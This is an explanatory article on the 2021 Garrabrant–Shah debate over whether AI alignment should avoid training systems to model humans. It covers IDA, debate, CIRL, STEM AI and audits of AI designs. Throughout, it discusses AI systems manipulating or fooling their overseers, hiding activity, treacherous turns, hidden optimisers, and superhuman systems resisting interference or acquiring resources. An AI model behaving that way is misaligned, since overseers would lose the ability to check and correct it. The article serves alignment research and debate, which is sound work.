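# The Garrabrant–Shah debate on whether AI alignment should avoid modelling humans

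## The 2019 argument that started the debate

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most proposals have the AI learn about people, including what they approve of, how they choose, and how they would answer a question. In February 2021, two alignment researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, debated online whether this is a mistake and whether the field should work more on capable systems that know little or nothing about people.

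Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known mostly for theoretical work on AI risk. Shah had only just reached DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Filan (2020), interviewing him that December, introduced him as a Berkeley graduate student who would soon start there. Years later Wiblin introduced him as the laboratory's head of AGI Safety and Alignment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

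Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement went back two years. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) made the case for caution about modelling humans, and Shah objected in the comments. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where much alignment research is first published, and MIRI reposted it on 22 February 2019. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and an associate of MIRI. Garrabrant said that Kumar wrote the post after listening to him rant.

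On 1 February 2021, LessWrong published the results of a vote on the best posts of 2019. The post that started the debate had ranked poorly, and a complaint about its rank led to a long exchange between Garrabrant and Shah in the comments below the results. On 20 February, *Scott and Rohin doublecrux on AI with human models* (2021) invited the public to watch them continue in a double crux, an exercise in which two people look for the particular claims that would change their minds. Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality moderated the conversation on 28 February, and the edited transcript came out on 4 August 2021.

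### Proposals that learn from people

In this debate, a human model is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Engineers may build one in on purpose, or the system may pick it up in training. Engineers would build one in because nobody knows how to write down human values. It looks easier to have the machine work them out from what people say, choose and approve of, and the best-known alignment proposals of the time all did some version of this.

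In Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), from 2016 and 2017, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI and combining the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answers directly, and this new AI helps the person in the next round. Because the training target is always something a person did, the AI learns how people split up problems and judge the pieces.

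HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH") is the ideal that IDA approximates. It consists entirely of human judgement, because it is a human who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In this method, developers train two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hoping that the judge can recognise flaws they couldn't find alone once an opponent points them out. But a debater wins by convincing the judge, so training rewards it for knowing what convinces judges.

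Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. It treats the AI and a human as partners with a shared goal that only the human knows. The AI infers the goal by interacting with the human, so it needs some account of how people's behaviour reflects their goals. People pursue their goals imperfectly, so a system that infers goals from behaviour also has to learn people's mistakes. Shah worked on this problem at Berkeley, and his interview with Filan was about an attempt to learn the goals and the mistakes at the same time. Learning both produces a richer model of humans, which is the kind of model Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about.

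### The transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as a yes-or-no judgement from someone with limited time to look. Human models capture the procedures. If a system optimises hard enough for a stand-in, the stand-in no longer matches what people want, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

Their example is an AGI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on data from a made-up city, and then on stranger data to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

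Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a lot depends on whether the system models people. If it knows about tunnels, timetables and passenger loads but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If training also taught it what reviewers approve of, a design can pass either by being good or by suiting the reviewers. The reviewers will not notice when a design suits them but isn't good, because their own judgement is the test. People prefer not to be fooled, and a good enough human model would include that preference, but avoiding the problem then depends entirely on the system having learned it correctly. The danger is greatest when a bad design that looks good is easier to come up with than a good one.

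What the developers have lost is an independent audit, a check by a judgement that training did not shape the system to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant put the loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is the difference between them. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A reliable witness's report removes all of it, so the mutual information between the toss and the report is one bit. If the witness is only guessing, the mutual information is zero. In the post, X is the system's output and Y is the reviewers' judgement. Human modelling raises I(X;Y) because the output then carries information about the reviewers.

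An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an audit. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are good, and 90% of those, or 54, look good. If the system knows nothing about its reviewers, perhaps 20% of the 40 bad designs, or 8, look good by accident. Then 54 of the 62 good-looking designs, or 87%, are good. If the system has learned what people approve of and 80% of the bad designs, or 32, look good, the share falls to 54 of 86, or 63%. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the reviewers' verdict and the design's real quality, which is what an auditor cares about.

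| Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good | What the verdict reveals about quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 0.39 bits |
| 80% | 63% | 0.01 bits |
| 90% | 60% | 0 bits |

In the bottom row bad designs look good as often as good ones do, and the developers might as well skip the audit.

Leaving out human models does not get rid of the problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds the surviving version may have flaws the reviewers cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant called this outer-loop optimisation. They thought it created much weaker pressure than a human model does, because engineers can repeat the process only so many times, while a system with a human model can optimise for predicted approval far more often within its own training or search. They compared this to a student who prepares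 for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material, so that as the score rises it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), published seven months after the post, reports a small real case. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model that was modest by later standards, on 60,000 comparisons in which hired labelers picked the best of four summaries. The labelers came to strongly prefer the model's summaries to ones people had written, but the researchers read the same summaries and disagreed. The model was mostly copying, and on news articles only 2.5% of its summary sentences did not already appear in the source. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and the researchers concluded that hurried labelers had learned to choose whatever was copied. The labelers' approval had stopped being a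 good measure of quality, roughly as the post predicts, and only the researchers, whose judgement had not gone into the training, noticed. But the researchers were human too, so learning to please one group of humans had not taught the model to fool another, which is a bit more comforting than the transit story.

In the February 2021 thread, Shah granted that fewer independent audits mean more risk if all else is equal. But he thought this effect was far smaller than that of getting the training scheme right, which makes the system more likely to be aligned before anybody audits it. The invented numbers can be changed to illustrate his view. If 80% of bad designs still look good, but the share of good designs rises from 60% to 86%, a good-looking design is again good 87% of the time. If learning about people improves the designs by that much, it makes up for the weaker audit. Shah also doubted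 that the audit could be very independent. An audit checks whether an output suits people, and a system whose outputs suit people must already hold some information about what people want, which is at least a partial human model.

### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Much of the remaining argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* assumes that developers have a sound theory of safe AI but make mistakes in implementing it. The system they build may differ slightly from the one they designed, so they would want every system close to the design to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant claimed that the very worst outcomes depend on information about humans, so a system without that information could still fail, but it would take a larger mistake to produce the worst failures.

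Their first example is wrongly encoded values. Developers might intend to build a system for a bounded task but, through some misunderstanding, build one that pursues an objective without limit. They argued that an abstract objective, such as puzzle solving, would then be better than one close to human preferences. As a toy case, they imagined a flipped sign that makes the system pursue the opposite of what people want.

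OpenAI researchers working on GPT-2 were training the model to continue stories in a cheerful tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from ordinary text, so the model kept writing natural English while being trained towards whatever labelers liked least. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out when the training run had finished. They described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". Unlike a puzzle solver, which would just get puzzles wrong if its reward were reversed, the model could produce exactly what people object to because its reward contained a good description of it.

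Shah did not find the argument compelling, because the only scenario he knew of in which such a mistake would be very bad was one where developers build a general-purpose optimiser, give it a mathematical description of human values and can never correct it afterwards. The GPT-2 bug partly supports each side. It showed that a sign error in learned preferences can really happen, and it produced the pattern that Kumar and Garrabrant had described. But the damage was confined to a single training run of an unreleased model that could only write text, and the researchers proposed preventing a repeat by letting any labeler stop the run. The danger described in the post requires a system that resists people's attempts to stop it or acts too quickly for them to do so.

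Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that hacking into secure systems, hiding one's activity and deceiving people are all much easier with a good psychological model of the people involved, which helps predict their mistakes and reactions. They wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Shah agreed without qualification. Later in the thread he added that he would be glad to see developers coordinate to use AI for science and manufacturing and keep it out of marketing and recommendation engines, where a system has strong incentives to learn how to influence people. But he did not think this counted against IDA or debate, since developers can apply those methods to many kinds of tasks.

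The argument from threats is that if an AI system holds an accurate copy of human values and cares about satisfying them, anyone who wants something from it can threaten to do things that humans abhor. A system that cares only about puzzles gives a blackmailer no reason to make such threats. Shah replied that this is an argument against alignment itself, since others can threaten any AI that shares your values. Threats against an AI that doesn't share them do you no harm, but he considered its lack of alignment a much bigger problem, so he preferred alignment.

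Tyre, who was reading along, suggested a case in between, in which a system has the right values but follows an exploitable decision theory, meaning a rule for choosing that lets others extort it. Tyre thought it would be good to design systems so that one such error does not cascade. Shah doubted that a neural network would contain a separate decision-theory part that developers could get right or wrong. He also argued that people presumably want an AI to be cautious about enormous decisions in unfamiliar situations, and that any reasonably intelligent system would know this. A system that gave in to a blackmailer without asking anybody would therefore be failing to do what people want, which he counted as a failure of alignment. This reply preserves his dilemma by defining "aligned" broadly enough to include competence under extortion. Tyre's point about containing errors still stands,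 although neither of them showed that leaving out human models is a good way to contain this one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also raised mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating computations that matter morally, for example because they can feel pain. A detailed enough model of a person might matter morally for the same reasons a person does. Shah thought this was worth worrying about for someone who expects alignment to fail. If alignment succeeds, he argued, people would presumably stop mind crime fairly quickly, and a short period of it would matter little compared with the whole future. He acknowledged that this argument relied on an ethical view that adds up welfare across everyone who will ever live. Readers who do not hold that view have less reason to discount the suffering during that period.

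The last item is unexpected agents. To predict what goal-directed people will do, a system may end up searching through possible reasoners for one that predicts correctly, and it could find one with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling makes this only slightly more likely. Shah agreed that there was only a small chance this would matter, and disputed that predicting human preferences has to increase that chance.

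Shah's broader complaint was that posts like this list ways things could go wrong without fully arguing how much each one matters. Garrabrant did not defend each item, but replied that the post had probably failed to convey his real reason, which had to do with how hard it is to tell safe reasoning about people from dangerous reasoning.

### The neglect claim and the vote

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their arguments as decisive, and they gave a section to the difficulties of doing without human models. But they thought a project should decide early whether to use them, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all. They also claimed that engineering research, meaning work that proposes an approach and lays out the next steps for trying it, took place almost entirely in settings with human models. Human models were part of the basic setup in IDA, debate, CIRL, value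 learning in general, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. Safety research that avoided human models tended to be theory, such as MIRI's work on the foundations of agency.

The post lists exceptions: designs that people can safely interrupt, measures of an AI's side effects, systems with narrow formal specifications, question-answering systems, and methods of confinement. Some of these, however, make most sense for an AI that acts in the world, which would probably have to model people anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledged that some results from the human-centred programmes might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human who gives the feedback. The gap they identified was therefore a shortage of concrete plans rather than a total lack of work.

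The post offered no such plan, which may be why it did poorly in LessWrong's review of posts from 2019. In the review, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and the post tied for 76th place among the 61 voters with the most standing on the site. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Garrabrant's at MIRI, was surprised, since he ranked it among the five or so most important posts of the previous five years for people in AI safety and machine learning. Several voters explained that they had skipped many alignment posts because they did not feel able to judge them. This cannot fully explain the low ranking, because alignment posts took the top two places, including one that Garrabrant co-wrote, and someone who looked at the figures reported that posts on AI had drawn about as many votes as the rest.

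Garrabrant said he was sad and unsurprised, having promoted the idea at conferences for a few years with little success. He thought the post had understated how neglected the area was, but he mostly blamed the neglect on the lack of an alternative. When people asked him what they should do instead, he had no answer. Shah also said he would be more excited if there were an alternative in view, but he thought it pretty unlikely that anyone would find a workable one. He had already objected in 2019 that systems avoiding human models would struggle to be useful and competitive. Neither changed the other's mind much in the thread, and they agreed to continue the discussion live, with a moderator.

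## What each side argued in 2021 and where they parted

Garrabrant thought the 2019 post had failed to convey his main reason for worrying about human models, which he set out in the February 2021 thread below *2019 review voting results*. It concerns where people can draw a line between the reasoning they will and won't allow in an AI system.

### Garrabrant's boundary

Garrabrant worried that safe and dangerous kinds of reasoning about people look very alike, though he did not think all such reasoning was dangerous. For example, a system that explains the risks of an operation to a patient has to work out what the patient already believes, what will frighten them and which words they will understand. A system trained to scare patients into having the operation has to work out the same things. Tyre suggested in the thread that there is no sharp line between good and bad ways of dealing with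 people. In a subject that doesn't involve people, tricking the judge looks nothing like the other ways of doing well, so it should be easier to notice.

Garrabrant argued that developers need a line that excludes all bad reasoning and allows enough good reasoning to get humanity past the danger from AI, even if it doesn't separate the two exactly. He suggested letting a system think about how to make better transistors, scanners or quantum computers, while keeping it from thinking about people, agency or the wider world at all. This would forbid a lot of harmless thought, but he thought the line might follow a real division in the subject matter, so that people could watch a system much more capable than themselves and still know that it was behaving.

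*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) contains the transcript of the live conversation, in which Garrabrant said he had long thought that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He believed that a system doing one is likely to slip into doing the other, but he worried more that an observer looking inside the system would struggle to tell which it was doing. He guessed that with perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he saw "no hope" of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseer from one doing IDA honestly.

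Even the easier check needed a tool that did not exist. Garrabrant pictured something like a test for mutual information between the system's contents and people. Donald Hobson, an audience member, thought this test would flag too much and should discount physics and other background facts. People are physical objects, so a system that knows physics already knows something about them. Garrabrant said he hadn't meant mutual information literally and that the right concept had not been invented yet. His closest example came from credit scoring. Developers who want a scoring model to ignore race can check whether its last layer still reveals an applicant's race, and then train the model until it doesn't. He wanted a much better version of this method for thoughts about people.

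Another listener asked about decision theory, because an AI that reasons only about agents in general might still attack the people running it without knowing they are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning scary, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah agreed that it should be off limits. But Garrabrant did not know whether an AI could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. If it can't, the topics that remain may be too limited for the AI to be useful.

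Garrabrant's case for working on science-only AI combined three claims: that developers can build an AGI that just solves physics problems, that it would be safer than one built along the lines of IDA, and that it would be enough to save the world. He saw a moderate probability that such systems would be significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability that they could be used to save the world. He thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention, because nearly every safety plan he knew of resembled either IDA or CIRL, and both might be mistakes. Shah was more pessimistic about each of the three claims, "but not by much". Their estimates for science-only AI therefore explain little of the disagreement, most of which must come from how they rated the alternative.

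### Task and feedback

Shah defended IDA by arguing that human modelling is a matter of degree, which he proposed placing on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's position on the scale depends mainly on what people want it to do, and much less on who or what supplies the training feedback. IDA is only a way of supplying feedback. A system that learns to design transistors with a human in the loop will mostly learn about transistors, or possibly about how people think about transistors. A marketing system will learn about people however its developers train it, because marketing requires predicting what buyers will do.

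He thought the same of debate, and probably of CIRL if developers use it for a bounded task. He disliked the more ambitious version of CIRL, in which a machine infers all of human values and then optimises the universe for them. He also thought no system could reach zero on the scale, because it could probably always learn something useful from the fact that humans decided to build it.

In the February thread, Shah pressed Garrabrant on where an incentive to manipulate would come from. He cited the experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which tested IDA on simple puzzles and used a program, not a person, to break the problems down. Shah asked whether the AI in those experiments had an incentive to manipulate the program, and whether anything would change if a person gave exactly the same feedback. Garrabrant answered no to both, in practice, but he thought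 this was because the puzzles were so simple that solving them required no information about how people work.

To explain when an incentive would appear, he wrote the goal of IDA as an equation:

X = Amplify_H(X)

In the equation X = Amplify_H(X), X is the AI system and Amplify_H(X) is the human H answering questions with help from copies of X. The equation holds when the system alone gives the same answers as the person does with its help. Suppose X estimates that a bridge can bear 40 tonnes, while the person, after consulting copies of X, says 100. Training could close this gap by moving X's answer towards 100, or by changing the help X gives so that the person says 40.

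Let x be X's own answer, h the help it gives, and a(h) the person's answer after receiving that help. If training reduces the squared error (x − a(h))², the slopes that tell it what to change are:

- for the answer, 2(x − a(h))
- for the help, −2(x − a(h)) · a′(h)

Here a′(h) is how much the person's answer shifts as the help changes. A training method that uses this slope to adjust the help teaches the system to steer the person. IDA treats the person's answer as a fixed target and adjusts only the X on the left of the equation, so it does not use the slope.

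Garrabrant therefore granted that IDA lacks the direct incentive to manipulate that he would expect from a process searching for any X that satisfies the equation. He suspected that a weaker incentive might return over many rounds, since each new X becomes the helper in the next, but he admitted he was confused about how chasing a moving target differs from searching for a fixed point. This protection from a direct incentive is specific to IDA. When developers reward a system for the rating a person gives its output, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's summaries, the system can earn the reward by swaying the rater.

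The remaining issue was prediction. IDA still rewards X for predicting the person over a wide range of questions, and Garrabrant thought prediction was so similar to manipulation that this reward amounts to an incentive to learn how to manipulate. Shah agreed that the two use many of the same skills. But he replied that the task largely determines how much general prediction of people a system has to do, and that a hypothetical incentive to manipulate matters little if training never acts on it.

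### The concession about oversight

Early in the live conversation, Garrabrant came close to agreeing with Shah. If people have some core decision-making skill that isn't specific to humans but that they can't write down as code, developers could use IDA to get that skill into a machine without the machine having to learn anything about those people. But Garrabrant then noticed that the people in IDA oversee the system as well as demonstrating how to do the task. He said oversight brings in "the richness of being human" even when the task, such as solving differential equations, avoids it. In the debate method, arguing before a judge has the same effect.

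Shah restated this more generally. If people give feedback only on results, such as whether the transistor works, the feedback can be fairly independent of people. Process-level feedback also covers how the system reached those results, so it reflects people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like, and the system will pick those up. The only exception would be if there were a correct way of judging reasoning that had nothing to do with humans. Garrabrant said this was a stronger claim than his own, and that he believed it, at least for the moment.

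Developers could avoid the problem by running IDA or debate on results alone, or by replacing the person with an automatic score. Both men thought this would defeat the purpose of these methods. Debate would become an ordinary two-player game, like the self-play DeepMind used to train AlphaZero at chess and Go. Shah would also have been reluctant because he was optimistic partly about the chance to correct how a system reasons.

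Garrabrant guessed that process-level feedback would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, and add about 1% to that in a sales or marketing system. He said he had made up the ten. The two guesses are consistent if the feedback adds roughly the same amount to each system. If it adds 9 units, for example, the physics system goes from 1 unit to 10, and the marketing system from 900 to 909. On these numbers the task still matters far more than the feedback, as Shah had claimed, because the marketing system ends up with about 90 times as much information about people. But nine-tenths of the physics system's information about people came from its overseers, which is Garrabrant's point. Garrabrant added that the feedback might bring a system closer to manipulation even where it hardly changes the amount of information.

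Later in the call, Shah said he had not appreciated this at the start and had been making a stronger claim.

How much Shah conceded depends on whether people can judge reasoning in a way that isn't peculiarly human, as his way out of the problem requires. During the questions, Garrabrant offered a related test. He thought IDA as Christiano intends it should work almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. The humans inside the system are there to break problems up and oversee the work, while most of the human values come from whoever is using it. Hobson objected that aliens wouldn't understand English. Garrabrant didn't think this mattered for a physics problem. For a social problem, he suggested that the aliens could break up the problem and humans could supply facts about society. He warned that he might have this wrong, and that he and Shah had perhaps not found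 the best version of IDA to argue about.

Passing the aliens test would show that IDA does not need anything specially human, but a system overseen by aliens would still learn about its overseers, and the aliens would then have the manipulation problem. Hobson raised a related worry, that information leaks through side channels even when the people in the system follow a strict procedure. Garrabrant accepted this in theory, but thought developers might get something great out of the system before the leaks caused trouble.

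### Two risks and two verdicts

Leaving out human guidance also has a safety drawback. The system then has to learn to reason by a process like evolution, in which training searches a huge space of possible ways of thinking and keeps whatever gets right answers. The resulting reasoning may be too alien for anyone to follow. Garrabrant also accepted that a wider search makes training more likely to produce a hidden optimiser with goals of its own. The 2019 post had described such unexpected agents as a danger of modelling humans, so this counted against his own side. With human guidance, the system's reasoning is more familiar, but overseers can no longer enforce a simple ban on thinking about people, and they may not be able to check whether the thoughts they allow are honest.

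Garrabrant at first suggested that IDA might be the riskier of the two, then backed off. He was sure only that the risks differ in kind and that researchers should try to reduce both. When Shah described the risk of alien reasoning as the result of giving no process-level feedback, Garrabrant conceded that, put that way, it might obviously be the larger risk. Alien reasoning is also a problem for his boundary, which depends on people looking inside a system and confirming that it is thinking only about physics. The stranger the system's reasoning, the harder that will be, and Garrabrant did not say how much this weakened his case.

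Shah thought a science-only AI would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it could hardly carry out a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it can defeat its overseers, then turns on them. He was much more scared of a science-only AI far beyond that level. If it had goals, it would have a reason to acquire resources, and so to study the world and the people in it. It might learn about people very quickly, and nobody would have taught it to care about what they want. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He did not want to rely on such systems forever, since human values have to be included at some point, and Shah was happy with a plan that only provided more time.

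They disagreed about how well oversight would work. They used the word broadly, to include training on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, searching a network for signs of deception and examining what a system would have done in other circumstances. Shah expected a system under good oversight to learn some things about people without manipulating them. He also thought that good reasoning is probably messy and that people can't separate it sharply from what humans want, so he doubted that anyone would find a clean boundary between the two. He preferred a plan that was likely to work and would "cut the risk in half" to one that was unlikely to work but might do more. Garrabrant had no plan he thought likely to work. He was drawn to science-only AI partly because its risks were so uncertain, which meant they might turn out to be lower.

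By the end of the call, Shah was a little more interested in avoiding human models, since process-level feedback might be introducing unnecessary risk, but he still wouldn't put resources into it. He thought IDA, considered as a whole plan, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant had not changed his mind much, and wanted the field to try many approaches because none of them satisfied him. If the value of an extra researcher is roughly a plan's chance of success divided by the number of people already working on it, Shah's estimate would favour IDA even if very few people were working on avoiding human models. But Garrabrant thought oversight of human-modelling systems would probably fail, and anyone who agrees with him has no reason to accept Shah's estimate.

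Shah summarised both positions soon afterwards in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that the main safety reason to avoid human models was to keep AI systems far from manipulation, and the main reason to use them was that humans would otherwise lose oversight of the system's thinking. He reported that Garrabrant thought avoiding human models was much more neglected than improving oversight, and repeated that he himself wanted a lot more work on oversight. He still favoured keeping AI out of sales and marketing, but saw this as roughly independent of technical research, at least for now.

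A commenter on Bensinger's transcript complained that Garrabrant and Shah had ignored money, arguing that companies will use whichever method gives the best results fastest and cheapest. Shah replied that they both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were, so he hadn't brought them up.

MIRI's *August 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described whether to avoid human modelling in the first AGI systems as one of the central questions in alignment strategy. The conversation left two parts of it open. The first was whether an AI that knows little about people could do enough science to make the world safe. Garrabrant avoided this because he did not expect his probability to fall so low that the work would stop being worthwhile. The second was whether overseers can trust a system that does model people. Tyre offered to continue with that question, but Garrabrant wanted to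 hear from the audience first.

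## Whether AI can do powerful science without learning about people

Shah objected in 2019 that an AI system will be less useful if it never receives information about what people want. The system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. If a fraction p of possible designs would satisfy people, picking one out takes about log₂(1/p) bits of information about what they want, which is about 20 bits when one design in a million is acceptable and about 40 when one in a trillion is. Shah concluded that research on avoiding human models is worthwhile mainly if one actor can accept lower performance, which a developer in a close race can't do.

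The objection is weaker for tasks that have a built-in test of success. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker can check whether a proof is valid without any information about people, although people still choose which theorems are worth proving. The objection is much stronger for tasks like the transit system, where nobody can write down a complete test.

Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated much of this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They wrote that their approach requires someone to turn useful tasks into precise ones that don't depend on people, and that only humans, or systems without human models, could do this. They admitted that even an AI that had mastered theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing would not obviously lead to a good future. They also allowed that copying some human ways of thinking might work best, and that doing so might bring in information about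 human preferences.

### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Garrabrant's at MIRI, gave the fullest account of the alternative, which he called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for looking inside it to make sure it was not modelling anything else. Hubinger judged this proposal and the other ten on the same four criteria.

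A training objective is *outer aligned* if people would like a system that really pursued it. Hubinger thought STEM AI's objective would probably fail this test, because the best possible solver of science problems would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering, whatever the problems were about.

*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger hoped that a model which never considers anything outside its science problems would not develop the bad behaviour in practice, even if an ideal solver would. But restricting the model's own reasoning to the sandbox isn't enough, because it could build another model that reasons about the outside world. To address this, he thought developers could try to prevent the model from running any optimisation process of its own, or allow only short-sighted ones,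 which evaluate an output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. He expected either rule to be easier to enforce without human models, since modelling agents makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

*Training competitiveness* is whether a leading developer could train the system without losing its lead. Hubinger left this open. Machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he did not know whether science would be harder for it than language.

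*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He considered this one of the biggest obstacles, because a system restricted to science can't do most of those jobs. But cures for major illnesses or working nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else AI might do. They could also give their owner a large enough lead to spend heavily on aligning other kinds of AI.

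Hubinger warned that STEM AI was the only proposal of the eleven that could not help with alignment research, because that research requires modelling people and STEM AI's safety comes from avoiding it. He also warned that it might produce technology that makes powerful AI much easier to build without making it any safer. Developers could aim the system at technologies that might help with alignment, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure how far that would work.

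### Turning Jupiter into a computer

Garrabrant's own plan relied on that kind of technology. He sketched it in the February 2021 thread, meaning it to be concrete and knowing it was unrealistic:

1. Researchers come to understand agency and intelligence well enough to know what they could safely do with unlimited computing power and perhaps reliable brain scans.
2. Meanwhile, developers build an AGI that does science and engineering without human models, and it produces a plan for turning Jupiter into a computer.
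3. People carry out the plan.
4. They use the computer for the safe procedure from step 1 or, if nobody has found a better idea, to run a literal HCH.

Human values enter only at the last step, and they come from copies of actual people rather than an AI's guesses about them. Garrabrant thought a literal HCH would be a lot safer than IDA, and that only computing power and technology separate the two. A science-only AI might supply both the computing power and the technology. The plan also avoids part of the problem Hubinger warned about, because people do the alignment theory themselves in step 1. But it includes no way to stop others from using the new technology to build dangerous AI before step 4.

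In the live conversation, Garrabrant made the same point with a stranger example. If physics gave unlimited computing power to anyone who could reverse one particular hash (a scrambled code that is easy to produce but very hard to undo), an AI that knew only computer science could get everything an HCH needs. He took this to show that whether science is enough depends on what the physical world makes possible, not on how intelligence works. Physics doesn't actually work this way, and he had no convincing story of how science could be enough in the real world.

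Steve Byrnes thought an AI that couldn't interact with people would be uncompetitive, and would seem unable to take over the world or help solve alignment. He found brain scanning a helpful suggestion but wasn't fully convinced. Ben Pace argued that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a lot of influence, and Shah replied that this would be hard for anyone who wasn't already a big power. Joe Collman pointed out that whoever ended up in charge would still have to make AI safe, which was the tricky part. Shah said he would bet against science alone being enough, but thought 99% confidence was probably a bit too high.

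Donald Hobson and Collman also doubted HCH itself. Hobson asked why anyone who could copy people would arrange them in a tree of questions instead of running copies of AI safety researchers for a virtual century. He expected a small HCH to roughly preserve human values, but thought a big one would fill up with "ultra-viral memes" that nobody had wanted. Collman worried about the motivation of the people in the tree. If the tree were asked whether it likes bananas, a person in it who cared about the world and could call on vast computing power might ignore the question and send back advice on saving lives. Garrabrant answered that he would not build an HCH out of such a person, and that most people in the tree would see that following instructions was the best way to help. Collman replied that with enough reflection nearly everyone would come round to his own view. The plan thus moves much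 of the safety problem to its last step, where people have to trust an enormous organisation of copied humans.

### Growth, agency and leaks

Shah trusted a science-only AI as long as it was not much smarter than people, since a stronger one could quickly learn about them by itself. Garrabrant thought converting Jupiter would probably require an AI well above that level, though he wasn't sure. If so, Garrabrant's example of how science could be enough needs the kind of system Shah trusted least. A less ambitious goal, such as better brain scanners, might not need one.

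Even a system banned from thinking about agents has to decide which lines of research deserve more effort, and Garrabrant thought this was already a bit like being an agent. He hoped a system could manage its effort without any representation of itself, but he did not know which parts of agency every powerful system ends up with. He said a lot of plans would be doomed if certain parts turned out to be unavoidable. The listener who had asked about decision theory also observed that it is much of what an AI would need to work on AI safety. A system banned from thinking about agents would therefore be even less able to help with alignment than one banned only from thinking about people.

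Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even abstract puzzles leak information about their designers, especially if the designers are using the puzzles to stand for human problems. Shah had done research that used such leaks to learn what people want. For example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that people have been taking care to walk around it, and so that they want it intact.

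Christiano, who had proposed IDA, took up the idea of hiding information in June 2021. He was worried about an AI that learns to answer questions by predicting what a human would say, when its developers want it to report what it knows. An AI that knew nothing about humans couldn't make those predictions, so answering honestly might become easier to learn. He granted that this would work if the AI were perfectly ignorant of humans. In practice, he thought, it would infer how people think from things they had made, and the training questions would reveal more. He said moderate leaks might be fine, but they would make him uncomfortable.

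Christiano's broader objection was that hiding information about humans from an AI is "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hoping that attackers never discover how it works. Cryptographers prefer methods that stay secure even when the attacker knows everything except a secret key. The information hidden from the AI would be a fixed set of facts, which the AI would get better at working out. Christiano strongly preferred methods that would hold up even if the AI had a good model of people. He said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed, but was not "nearly that desperate yet".

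### Where the strongest results came from

In the live conversation, Shah said he would probably bet against anyone training an AI to do good general scientific reasoning without learning it from humans, because a search resembling evolution would be much harder. He also thought developers would have adopted human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, since it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant had suggested that without safety concerns the field would have looked more like what he was advocating, but on reflection he thought Shah was right.

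Human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots within two years. This fits the second forecast but doesn't quite confirm it, because safety researchers, including Christiano, had done much to develop the method, and nobody can observe what the field would have done without them.

On the first forecast, narrow systems give Garrabrant some support. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can do some science without modelling humans. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the predictions to DNA, RNA and many drug-like molecules. It depended heavily on human work, because it learned from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, but what it learned about was molecules. The scientists' choice of proteins reveals a little about what they care about, but hardly enough to help anyone manipulate them. However, Garrabrant's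 plan needs a system that can take on unfamiliar problems in other fields, which AlphaFold can't do.

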